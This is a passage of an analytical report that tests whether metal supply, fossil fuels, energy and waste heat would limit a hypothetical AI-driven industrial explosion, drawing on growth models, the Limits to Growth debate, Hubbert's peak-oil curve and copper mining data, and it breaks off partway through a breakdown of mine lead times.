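# Raw materials, energy and waste heat as limits on AI-driven industrial growth

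## The question, the units and the growth path to be tested

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production. It would begin once artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could do all the work of making things, including more robots. Some analysts calculate that the world's stock of factories, power stations and machines could then double about once a year, whereas today doubling takes decades. Such growth would still need metal and energy, and nearly all the energy would end up as heat that the Earth has to shed. The question is how soon the supply of metal, the supply of energy or the buildup of heat would stop the growth.

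In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that industry grows slowly now because factories can't produce the workers they need. A workshop that buys a second lathe, for example, needs a second machinist. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building factories faster would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. If it can also run robots, factories can produce their own workers. Output can then go into building more capacity, which yields more output, so growth compounds.

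Once labor no longer limits industrial growth, the natural candidates for the next limit are raw materials, energy and waste heat. Machines can make more machines, but they cannot make ore or enlarge the planet that catches sunlight and radiates heat to space.

### How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

Binder's calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder took the US tables for 2017, which cover 398 sectors, and added government data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. He then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything.

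The condition he solves is a balance of supply and use:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that other industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is new equipment for an economy growing at rate g. The matrix B holds each industry's capital intensity, the value of plant and equipment it needs per unit of yearly output. Only one mix of industries can sustain the highest possible g, and the solution gives both the mix and the rate.

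Suppose an economy has a single industry, where each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs, causes 10 cents of wear, and needs 50 cents' worth of equipment. Dividing the remaining 40 cents by the 50 cents of equipment gives a growth rate of 0.8 per year. Anything that raises the amount of equipment needed per dollar of output, such as poorer ore, lowers that rate.

Binder's rates are continuous growth rates, like continuously compounded interest. At a rate g, the economy grows by a factor of e^(gt) in t years and doubles every 0.693/g years. At 0.79 per year, output multiplies by 2.2 in a year and doubles in just under eleven months, so the rate should not be read as 79% growth or 0.79 doublings a year.

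His main results assume "emergency" utilization, in which plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row below adds one complication to the row above it.

| What the calculation includes | Continuous rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, all output reinvested | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
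| Doubled mining and fossil-fuel costs | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Delivery and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary saving, with people consuming part of output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The delays are short, averaging one month for equipment and six for structures. If structures took an average of two years to become useful, the delays alone would lower the figure from 0.79 to 0.49. The result does not seem specific to the United States. A coarser version of the calculation, with free labor, gave 0.39 for Germany, 0.68 for France and 0.54 for the US.

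The cost of machine labor is less certain. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. He also assumes a figure for the computing needed to match a human brain, for which plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. When he makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, a doubling time of a year and a half. His later essay says a tenfold cost increase has no significant effect on growth, which is hard to reconcile with his own table. Even at the lower rate, the economy would double many times faster than today's.

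Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar figure by rougher means in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note. They made two estimates:

- American manufacturing produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four.
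- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories, and to build them quickly, stretches this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labor in robot-making shortens it again.

Both methods produce a doubling time of about a year or less, and the paper gives more weight to the factory estimate. Its real-world estimate is looser, with initial doubling times "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper credits him and a colleague with suggesting the factory method.

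Both analyses assume automation has already been achieved. Binder also holds technology fixed at 2017 methods, which probably makes his rate too low if AI improves those methods. But neither estimate covers how likely any of this is. The person who cross-posted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

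Critics reject the premise that every input can keep pace with the machines. People may still have to do some tasks, and a shortage of human labor would then limit everything that depends on those tasks. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold before labor runs short. This is a fair point about the early years, but twentyfold growth takes only a little over four doublings. After that, his reply depends on a guess that someone will have automated the remaining tasks. He concedes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but he reads their forecasts as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen.

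### The test path

This report uses one growth path to time all the limits. On this path, physical output doubles every year from the date of full automation, whenever that comes. This is a continuous growth rate of 0.69 per year, between Binder's 0.59 and 0.79.

A two-year doubling time is a sensible slower case. It is close to Binder's figure with ordinary saving, and he also expects an economy that gave up fossil fuels to double in closer to two years than one. Energy use is a reasonable stand-in for physical activity when estimating today's pace of growth. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), world energy supply rose 1.7% in 2025, a rate that would double it in 41 years.

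| Years after full automation | Test path | Two-year doubling | Today's pace (1.7% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1.40 |

The figures are multiples of output at the start. On the test path, output doubles ten times in ten years, which multiplies it by 1,024. For comparison, the Energy Institute reports that the world economy grew 14-fold over the past 75 years, while energy demand grew sixfold. Output on the test path passes 14 times its starting level before the end of the fourth year.

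Real growth would start more slowly than the test path, because today's economy makes many consumer goods but few of the machine tools that an industrial explosion needs. Binder therefore expects electricity output to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If he is right, a limit that the test path reaches in its third year could arrive several years later.

Metal demand, however, could grow faster than the growth path. In the fastest-growing mix of industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, primary metals rise from 0.6% of output to 6.7%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Binder warns against reading these dollar shares too literally, because prices would shift as the economy changed. Still, it is fairly clear that an economy devoted mainly to copying its own equipment uses more metal per unit of output than one that mostly provides services.

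### Where energy starts

A watt is one joule per second, and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts. Watts measure three different quantities, and confusing them can make an estimate several times too high or too low.

Primary energy is the energy in fuel and other sources before conversion losses. The Energy Institute puts the 2025 total at just over 600 exajoules (600 billion billion joules). That is an average of about 19 TW over the year, which rounds to 20 TW.

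Average electrical power is much smaller. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, reports that demand rose by 849 terawatt-hours in 2025. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) cites Ember's total for the year as 31,779 terawatt-hours, up 2.8%. That total is equivalent to an average of 3.6 TW.

Peak solar capacity is the power panels deliver in full sun. Their average output over days and nights is far lower, so a terawatt of panels supplies much less energy than a terawatt of steady generation.

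If energy use grows in proportion to output, primary energy use on the test path passes 200 TW in the fourth year and reaches roughly 20,000 TW in the tenth. An electric economy would need somewhat less, because about two-thirds of today's energy supply is lost as waste heat before it does useful work. But even cutting energy use per unit of output to a third would delay reaching any given level of energy use by only about a year and a half.

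### Stocks, flows and what counts as a reserve

A stock limit is set by the total amount of something that exists or that people can recover. A flow limit is set by how much the world can produce per year, however much lies in the ground. Either limit can apply to copper. There might be plenty in the ground but too few open mines to dig it up. Sunlight won't run out on any timescale that matters here, but only so much of it reaches the Earth each second. Waste heat is also subject to a flow limit, because the planet can radiate only so much without warming.

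Stock limits need particular care because reserves, the most quoted figure for any metal, include only the part of known deposits that companies can mine profitably with today's prices and methods. *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), compares reserves to a working inventory, which companies enlarge as the business requires. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Mines have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes.

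Resources, the wider category, cover all of a material that people might one day extract. They include identified deposits, which geologists have evidence for, and may also include undiscovered ones, whose existence geologists only infer. Copper totals depend on what is counted. The USGS data sheet *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives identified resources as 2.1 billion tonnes, but this includes 600 million tonnes already mined.

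| Material | Mined per year (tonnes) | Reserves (tonnes) | Resources (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | 2.5 billion | 190 billion | over 800 billion |
| Bauxite (aluminum ore) | 450 million | 29 billion | 55–75 billion |
| Copper | 23 million | 980 million | 1.5 billion identified, 3.5 billion undiscovered |
| Nickel | 3.7 million | 130 million | over 350 million |
| Lithium | 290,000 | 30 million | about 115 million |
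| Rare earths (as oxides) | 390,000 | over 90 million | no total given |

The copper row comes from Flanagan, and the yearly output figures for lithium and rare earths come from USGS. All three output figures are for 2025. The remaining figures come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which draws mostly on the previous year's USGS edition and does not separate identified from undiscovered deposits.

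Dividing iron ore reserves by yearly output gives 76 years of supply if output stays constant. If mining instead doubles every year, total extraction after t years is today's yearly output times (2^t − 1)/0.693, and the 190 billion tonnes of reserves run out in a little under six years. The full 800 billion tonnes of resources, more than four times as much ore, last just under eight. If mining doubles every two years, the reserves last nine and a half years and the resources between thirteen and fourteen.

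The same arithmetic applies to flow limits. If the world could raise its yearly supply of something to at most ten times today's level, the test path would reach that limit after 3.3 years. It would reach a limit of a hundred times today's level after 6.6 years. Doubling a flow limit delays the date at which growth reaches it by one doubling time, and doubling a stock much larger than a year's use delays its exhaustion by nearly as long. A large error in a resource estimate therefore changes the date of the limit only slightly.

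This gives some reason to doubt Binder's confidence about minerals. He calls iron "geologically unconstrained at any plausible scaling factor", but his metal-by-metal estimates stop at an economy ten times the present size, which the test path passes early in its fourth year. The depletion dates for iron are not predictions, because miners would turn more rock into reserves as they went and designers could use less steel in each machine. To stay on the test path, though, they would have to find enough extra ore or savings every year to cover another doubling.

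## Oil, and fifty years of forecasts that resources would run out

People have been predicting for well over a century that vital materials will run out, and their record is poor. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run short of coal and that nothing could replace it. In 1909 the US Geological Survey forecast that American oil output would fall to zero by about 1935, and it repeated the forecast for almost twenty years. In 1924 a prominent geologist predicted that the world's copper would last barely two decades. Crawford, in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, collects these cases and argues that the forecasters all made the mistake of treating resources as fixed.

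The depletion dates for iron ore in the previous section were calculated in a similar way. Whether they deserve the same distrust depends on what increased supply in the past and how long that took.

### What *The Limits to Growth* calculated

The most famous of these forecasts came from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, began by dividing known reserves by yearly use. For oil this gave 31 years. But consumption was growing, so they corrected the figure:

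years left = ln(rs + 1) / r

Here s is the number of years that reserves would last at constant use, and r is the growth rate of consumption. Oil reserves would last 31 years at constant use, but only 20 if use grew at the projected 3.9% a year. Five times as much oil would last 50 years at that growth rate. By the same formula, gold would last nine years, zinc 18 and copper 21.

Critics are a little unfair when they quote these numbers as failed predictions. Meadows and colleagues wrote that real availability would also depend on ore grades, costs, new mining methods and substitution, and they built a separate model that included these factors. In their chromium example, rising prices led users to switch to other metals, and the supply lasted 125 years instead of the 95 given by the formula. Doubling the reserves added only another 20 years.

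The Limits to Growth (1972) relied mainly on World3, a computer model of population, industry, farming, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Industry in World3 grows by turning part of its output into new capital. As the best deposits run down, industry has to devote more of its capital to obtaining materials, which leaves less to invest. The "standard run" assumes that past patterns continue and that the world starts with enough resources to last 250 years at 1970 rates of use. In this run, investment eventually becomes too low to replace the capital that wears out, industry collapses, and population falls as food and health services fail.

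The team then removed one obstacle after another.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, which cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| Also three-quarters less pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| Also doubled farm yields | Pollution |
| Also voluntary birth control | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together |

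Growth ended before 2100 in all of these runs. The model avoided collapse only when people deliberately held population and industry steady.

Meadows and colleagues wrote in *The Limits to Growth* that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", and they left the vertical scales off their graphs so that nobody would read exact values from them. But they also wrote that, without major changes, growth in population and industry would certainly stop within a century. The book's central claim is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests, and it hasn't failed yet, because the century ends around 2072.

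### How World3 compares with the data

Economists attacked the model at once. A group led by Sam Cole objected in 1973 that the modellers had chosen pessimistic values, and that small changes to a few of them could turn collapse into growth. William Nordhaus complained that the equations had no grounding in data. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 study that found the model so sensitive to some parameters that the modellers had to tune them to get the published results. But Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) argue in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* that later data have largely answered these criticisms, because the world has tracked several of the scenarios.

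Studies differ on which scenarios best match the data. Graham Turner found in 2008 that three decades of data fitted the standard run best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of the model and found the closest match with two other scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with exceptionally rapid technological progress. The doubled-resources scenario ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the technology scenario leads to a later and milder decline.

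Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the World3 model to about fifty years of data. They selected 35 parameters and had an algorithm adjust them one at a time, which reduced the overall error by 18% compared with the standard run. The refitted model also collapses from resource depletion, and it does so between 2024 and 2030.

That date is unreliable. The fit uses fossil fuel consumption as its measure of resources, which reveals little about how much is left. While growth continues, a world with a small stock looks almost the same as a world with a large one. In the standard run, about 95% of the resources of 1900 were still in the ground in 1970. The refitted model also matches the resource data slightly worse than the standard run does, and it puts labor force participation at 102%. Nebel and colleagues warn against trusting the timing of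 the peak.

The collapse has not appeared so far. World energy supply was still growing in 2025, as the previous section noted, but this is early evidence because the forecast window runs until 2030. The essay *A New Calculation of Global Trends* uses the refitted model to investigate why the expected slump hadn't arrived, and concludes that the model can offer only rough guidelines.

Defenders of World3 have a better argument than its match with data. As *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports, they point out that most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions, so errors in individual parameters may not matter much. But the model's structure makes that outcome very likely. Crawford objects that technology enters World3 as a one-time change, such as a single cut in pollution, and never as continuing improvement. If use grows exponentially and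 improvements happen only once, any finite stock soon runs out. The disagreement is about how long improvement can keep pace with growth, and World3 can't settle it because the answer is built into the model's assumptions.

### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon tried to settle whether resources were running out by betting on the prices of raw materials. Ehrlich had forecast mass starvation as population outgrew food supply, while Simon thought that more people meant more inventors. Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year, and bet that their prices would fall. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years.

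Ehrlich lost the bet, but Kleijn (2012) notes in *Materials and energy* that he would have won if it had started two years earlier or five years later. Ehrlich blamed his loss on cheaper oil and the recession of the 1980s. Kleijn doubts this, since only tin followed the oil price closely and metal prices kept falling through the prosperous 1990s. He thinks a more likely cause is that metal use per person had stopped rising in the rich countries. When China industrialized in the 2000s, demand jumped and the prices of non-fuel commodities almost doubled after inflation.

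A ten-year price bet is therefore a poor test of how much metal the Earth holds. Over a decade, prices mostly reflect whether demand has grown faster than companies could open mines. The bet is thus more relevant to an industrial explosion than Simon or Ehrlich intended, because demand that doubles every year would be a far larger shock than China's growth.

### Hubbert's curve and the peak that moved

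M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, had a more careful method than dividing reserves by use. In 1956 he pointed out that a region's oil output must start at zero and return to zero, and that the area under the curve can't exceed the total recoverable oil. The formula he later used was

yearly output = kQ(1 − Q/U)

where Q is the oil extracted so far, U is all the oil that anyone will ever extract, and k is the early growth rate. At first Q is small and output grows exponentially. As Q approaches U, the term in brackets shrinks and pulls output down. The peak comes when half the oil is gone.

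Hubbert assumed that the United States would eventually yield 150 to 200 billion barrels, which put the peak between 1965 and 1970. American output did peak in 1970, at about 3.5 billion barrels a year, and then declined for decades. The accurate forecast made him famous. For the world he assumed 1,250 billion barrels and a peak around 2000. By 2024 the world had extracted about a quarter more than his assumed total.

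His followers made similar forecasts using larger estimates of the total oil. In 1998 the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère forecast that conventional oil would peak before about 2010. For a while they seemed to be right. Conventional output leveled off in the 2000s, and in 2008 the price of a barrel came close to $150.

Shale oil then proved wrong the forecast that total supply would fall. Geologists had long known that shale held oil, but it was too expensive to extract until drilling companies learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid. US output had fallen to about 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, but according to Crawford it reached a record 4.8 billion in 2024.

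Hubbert's formula can't predict such an event because U is an input. His American forecast worked while oil companies used roughly the methods he had in mind, and it failed once they changed them. Newer models have the same weakness. In the model in *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy* (2025), oil production rises, peaks and declines however the parameters vary. A finite stock more or less guarantees that shape, but the date of the peak depends on how large the stock turns out to be.

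### Why reserves grow

How much oil counts as reserves depends on its price. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lists the prices at which different sources break even: $27 a barrel for onshore fields in the Middle East, $43 in deep water, $55 for North American shale, $65 for oil sands and $90 in the Arctic. If companies expect a price of $50, shale oil doesn't count as a reserve. If they expect $70, shale and oil sands both do, although the amount of oil in the ground is the same.

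Higher prices also pay for exploration and for research into cheaper methods, so an expected shortage tends to lead to new supply. Reserves are a working inventory, so a low ratio of reserves to yearly use may only mean that nobody has yet looked for the supply needed in later years.

In 1970 known oil reserves were 455 billion barrels. With growing use, they should have run out around 1990. By the end of 2024 the world had extracted 1,572 billion barrels, most of them after 1970, and Binder estimates that another 1,500 billion remain recoverable.

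This doesn't make supply unlimited, but it changes the form scarcity takes. President Truman created the Paley Commission in 1951 to study American supplies of raw materials. In a passage Kleijn quotes, the commission warned that the danger was each pound of material taking ever more labor and capital to obtain, not people waking up to find the last barrel gone. When the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse checked American data for 1870 to 1958, they found that technology had lowered these costs faster than depletion raised them for everything except forests.

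### Does the record carry over to yearly doubling?

Historically, the recoverable stock of a resource has usually turned out to be much larger than the reserves reported at the time, and this should hold at any speed of growth. New supply has also arrived in time, but that was when demand grew by a few percent a year, so this pattern is harder to extend to faster growth.

In the formula from *The Limits to Growth*, extra reserves add less time the faster consumption grows. At 3.9% growth, multiplying oil reserves by five extended their life from 20 years to 50. On the test path, where r is 0.69, the same fivefold increase, a half-century's worth of discoveries, extends their life from 4.5 years to 6.8.

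The shale boom is a useful guide to how fast oil supply can respond, because it was one of the quickest large expansions in the history of oil. US output took about ten years to double from its low point in 2008. Meadows and colleagues projected 3.9% annual growth in oil use, which would double it roughly every 18 years, so a ten-year response takes a little over half a doubling time. To respond within the same fraction of a doubling time on the test path, the industry would have to complete the same expansion in less than seven months.

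AI could speed up the response. Automated laboratories might find better drilling methods, and robots could build rigs without waiting for trained crews. It's hard to say how much time this would save, since companies have only ever developed oil fields with human labor. But companies would still need to survey rock, drill test wells and lay pipelines, and some of that work has to happen in sequence.

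The argument Meadows and colleagues made about delays has aged better than their critics allow. They argued that delays do little harm in a system that changes slowly but cause serious trouble in one that changes fast, just as a driver's slow reactions become dangerous at high speed. An industry growing by a few percent a year has time to adjust to a shortage, but one that doubles every year could build a huge stock of oil-burning machines before anyone learned that the fuel for them wouldn't be available.

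### How far could oil take an industrial explosion?

To work out how much oil it would take to build a second copy of the world's capital stock, Binder first estimates how much went into the existing one. Investment has averaged about a quarter of world output, and the industries that supply it use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the economy as a whole. From this he concludes that roughly a third of all oil extracted so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into buildings, machines and infrastructure that still exist. People burned the rest in transport, heating and other everyday uses. His estimate of a third is at or slightly below the low end of what his inputs imply.

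Doubling the economy would therefore take another 500 billion barrels, plus whatever people burn in the meantime. Binder puts the total at 700 billion to 1,000 billion. The remaining 1,500 billion barrels would be enough, but producers would then have extracted 70–80% of all recoverable oil, up from about half today, and the capital needed per barrel would roughly double. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 billion to 3,500 billion barrels, which is impossible with current technology. Oil shale, a rock that producers must heat to obtain oil, might add 1,000 billion to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost. That would put a fivefold economy at the edge of what is possible, but a tenfold economy would still be out of reach.

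The estimate is rough. Binder assumes that builders would use as much oil per machine as they did in the past, when they had little reason to economize. He also admits that an industrial explosion would mainly copy the industries that make capital goods, which takes less oil than copying everything.

The bigger omission is how long the oil would take to extract. Five hundred billion barrels is almost 14 years of output at today's rate of about 100 million barrels a day. Even if oil use only kept pace with economic output, production would have to reach 200 million barrels a day by the end of the first year. Binder's cost curve steepens above 110 million barrels a day, a level that the test path passes in about seven weeks. In an explosion that ran on oil, the rate of production would therefore limit growth within the first year, well before the total stock did.

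Expensive oil would slow growth, but in Binder's model it would not cause the collapse seen in World3. If oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital per unit of output, his growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.58 per year. At twenty times as much capital, it falls to 0.23, and the economy still doubles every three years. As Meadows and colleagues described, extraction absorbs capital that could have built something else. But unlike World3, Binder's model has no fixed stock of oil and gas that can run out, so it can't show what happens when they do.

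### Gas, coal and the climate

The world has used much less of its gas and coal than of its oil. The table uses Binder's estimates of what remains and current annual output to show how long each fuel would last if its use grew as fast as the economy.

| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Yearly output | Lasts on test path (years) | Lasts with two-year doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
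| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 37 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Natural gas (trillion cubic meters) | 150 | 790 | about 4 | 7.1 | 12 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | 9,600 | about 9 | 9.5 | 17 |

At present rates of output, the remaining coal would last about 26 times as long as the remaining oil, but on the test path it lasts less than five years longer. These dates are also generous, because they ignore how quickly companies can open wells and mines and assume that each fuel meets only its own share of demand. If gas and coal also had to replace oil, they would run out sooner.

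By Binder's test of how much fuel it takes to copy the capital stock, gas can support more growth than oil. Doubling the economy would take about 75 trillion cubic meters of gas, and growing it fivefold would take about 300 trillion. Growing it tenfold would take 675 trillion and leave little gas in reserve, so he expects gas to become a limit at eight to ten times today's economy. The test path reaches that size in a little over three years. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that gas, like oil, can support only a doubling, but this doesn't match his detailed figures.

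Coal would get more expensive as miners moved from surface pits to deep seams. Surface mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin produce coal at $11 a short ton, compared with more than $60 in underground Appalachian mines, where each miner produces about a twelfth as much per hour. Robots would remove part of that disadvantage. Even if coal mining needed twenty times as much capital, Binder's growth rate would fall only to 0.71. Coal can also replace some oil, since chemists have known for about a century how to turn it into gasoline.

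The stronger objection to coal is what burning it would do to the climate. Binder calls coal use on this scale catastrophic but gives no figures. Fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, according to the central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. By a rough calculation, if emissions doubled every year, the first five years would release 1.7 trillion tonnes and add nearly 0.8°C to the warming so far. The sixth year alone would add about as much again. With a two-year doubling time, the first 0.8°C would take a little over eight years.

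Warming wouldn't physically stop factories from building more factories, at least at first. It would limit growth only if governments or the owners of the machines chose to respect it as a limit, or if they captured the carbon dioxide, which takes energy and equipment. On the test path, they would have little time to choose, because an economy still running on fossil fuels in its fifth year would do more damage in the following twelve months than in all the previous years since full automation.

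## Copper: how much is needed and how fast mines can open

An industrial explosion without fossil fuels would have to run on electricity, and nearly every device that generates, carries or uses electricity contains copper. Only silver conducts better, and it costs far too much for ordinary wiring. In a motor, current in copper windings creates the magnetic field that turns the shaft. In a generator, turning the shaft produces current in the windings. A transformer uses a pair of windings to raise or lower the voltage. Aluminum can replace copper in some uses, mainly overhead power lines, but it conducts only 60% as well and so needs thicker wire.

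The amounts vary enormously from one use to another. These are typical figures from S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026), a study by a financial data company:

| Item | Copper content |
|---|---|
| Underground transmission cable | 19,500 kg per km |
| Underground distribution cable | 3,700 kg per km |
| AI training data center (outside China) | 39,000 kg per megawatt |
| Solar farm | 2,200 kg per megawatt of peak capacity |
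| Battery-electric car | 72 kg |
| Car with a combustion engine | 25 kg |
| Humanoid robot | 4–8 kg |

Building eight billion robots, about one for every person alive, would not by itself exhaust the world's copper. They would need at most 64 million tonnes, which is less than three years of mining at today's rate of 23 million tonnes a year. Nearly half the copper in a robot is in the motors that move its joints.

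### AI's direct share of demand

The world used about 28 million tonnes of copper in 2025, including recycled metal. S&P Global expects 42 million in 2040, divided as follows.

| Use (million tonnes a year) | 2025 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, appliances, machinery and other traditional uses | 18 | 23 |
| Grids, renewable power, batteries and electric vehicles | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Data centers | 1.1 | 2.5 |
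| Defense | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Data centers use about 4% of copper now and would use 6% in 2040, a figure that includes a million tonnes for the power lines and generators that serve them. General electrification adds five times as much new demand as data centers. Expensive copper is unlikely to stop anyone from building a data center, because the copper in a 230-megawatt AI training center costs about $115 million, while the whole center costs about $3 billion.

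These forecasts assume an ordinary economy, and S&P Global considers it too early to estimate AI's indirect effects on copper demand. In an industrial explosion, those effects would account for nearly all of the added demand. If copper use grew as fast as output on the test path, the increase S&P Global expects over 15 years would happen in seven months.

### What the forecast shortfalls mean

Even the slow version looks difficult to supply. S&P Global expects mine output to peak at 27 million tonnes in 2030 and fall to 22 million by 2040 as old mines run down. It expects recycling to grow from 4 million tonnes to 10 million, which would still leave supply 10 million tonnes short of demand. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects mined supply to fall 25% short of what the world needs in 2035. However, it forecasts that demand will grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, half of S&P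 Global's figure, according to *Acid test* (2026), a news article on the agency's latest outlook.

Both gaps measure supply that nobody has arranged yet, and neither is a prediction that buyers will go without that much copper. In this they are a little like a low ratio of reserves to yearly use. Analysts add up the expected output of existing mines and known projects, discount the projects that may never go ahead, and compare the total with demand. S&P Global counts only 40% of the output from projects it classes as possible. If demand did run ahead of supply, higher prices would curb use and revive projects that had looked too expensive. The IEA's forecast gap was 30% a year earlier and shrank as projects advanced, mainly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia.

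Some caution about S&P Global's figures is also warranted, because most of the study's sponsors are mining companies, which would benefit from faster permits. But the IEA finds a large gap too, and the price of copper suggests that supply is already tight. It averaged $9,500 a tonne in 2025 and passed $14,000 in May 2026.

S&P Global calculates that about 60% of new projects would earn a 15% return at the 2025 price, so the higher price should make more of them worth opening. But all the projects in that calculation, including the most expensive, would together produce only about 11 million tonnes a year. If all of them opened tomorrow, mine output would rise by roughly half, and growth on the test path would use up the increase in about seven months.

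Existing mines aren't always reliable either. According to *Acid test*, disruptions removed 1.5 million tonnes of output in 2025, over 6% of world supply. A mudflow cut production at Grasberg in Indonesia to about half its 2024 level, and the mine may not recover fully until 2028. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about half of the world's seaborne trade in sulfur. Sulfur is used to make sulfuric acid, which miners need for the leaching process that yields more than 15% of mined copper. Expanding that process rapidly would mean expanding acid production rapidly too. Smelters, which turn concentrated ore into metal, have some spare capacity for now, and those outside China run at less than 70% of capacity.

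### How long the copper in the ground would last

People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper so far. Flanagan puts the total at 600 million tonnes as of 2015, and ten more years of mining bring it to about 800 million. This may be somewhat low, because 712 million tonnes have been mined since 1970 alone. At 23 million tonnes a year, mining another 800 million would take 35 years.

Estimates of how much copper remains differ more widely. Flanagan puts identified and undiscovered resources at 5 billion tonnes in total, from which we should subtract the roughly 200 million tonnes mined since 2015. Totals nearer 6 billion seem to include copper already mined. S&P Global's regional figures for known deposits add up to about 3.1 billion tonnes, roughly twice Flanagan's figure for identified deposits.

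As with iron ore, the disagreement makes little difference on the test path. In the table, mine output is assumed to start at 23 million tonnes a year and grow without interruption.

| Amount of copper | Years at constant output | Years on test path | Years with two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million tonnes (as much as all past mining) | 35 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 980 million tonnes (reserves) | 43 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
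| 3.1 billion tonnes (known deposits, S&P Global) | 135 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| 5 billion tonnes (identified and undiscovered, Flanagan) | 217 | 7.2 | 12.5 |

The reserves would run out in about five years, and all the copper that geologists think exists in minable deposits, 5 billion tonnes, would run out a little over two years later. The five-year figure is too pessimistic, because reserves would grow in the meantime. The seven-year figure would be harder to extend through exploration, because the 5 billion tonnes already include undiscovered deposits.

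The table may understate the difficulty. By the time mines had supplied a second 800 million tonnes, the economy on the test path would be 25 times its original size. If the amount of copper in use had to double along with the economy in the first year, mines would need to produce 35 times as much as they do now.

An industrial explosion wouldn't copy everything that contains copper, though. Flanagan reports that 42% of copper products in the United States go into buildings and only 7% into industrial machinery. Building enough solar farms to match today's electricity supply would take roughly 40 million tonnes of copper, if the panels average a fifth of their peak output. That estimate leaves out most of the grid, but it is only about 5% of 800 million tonnes. A first doubling of industrial capacity would therefore probably need well under 800 million tonnes, though nobody seems to have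 calculated the amount item by item.

### Why a copper mine takes 17 years

All of this assumes that mines can open on schedule, but mines have never opened nearly this fast. World copper mine output has grown by about 7 million tonnes since 2010, or 2.4% a year. At that rate, it would take 29 years to double.

The mine lead time, from discovery of a deposit to first production, averages 17 years for copper in *Copper in the Age of AI*. The study covers 214 mines and divides the time into three parts:

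- 12.2 years for discovery, exploration, technical and environmental studies, permits and lawsuits
- 2.6 years before the owners decide to build
- 2.3 years for construction

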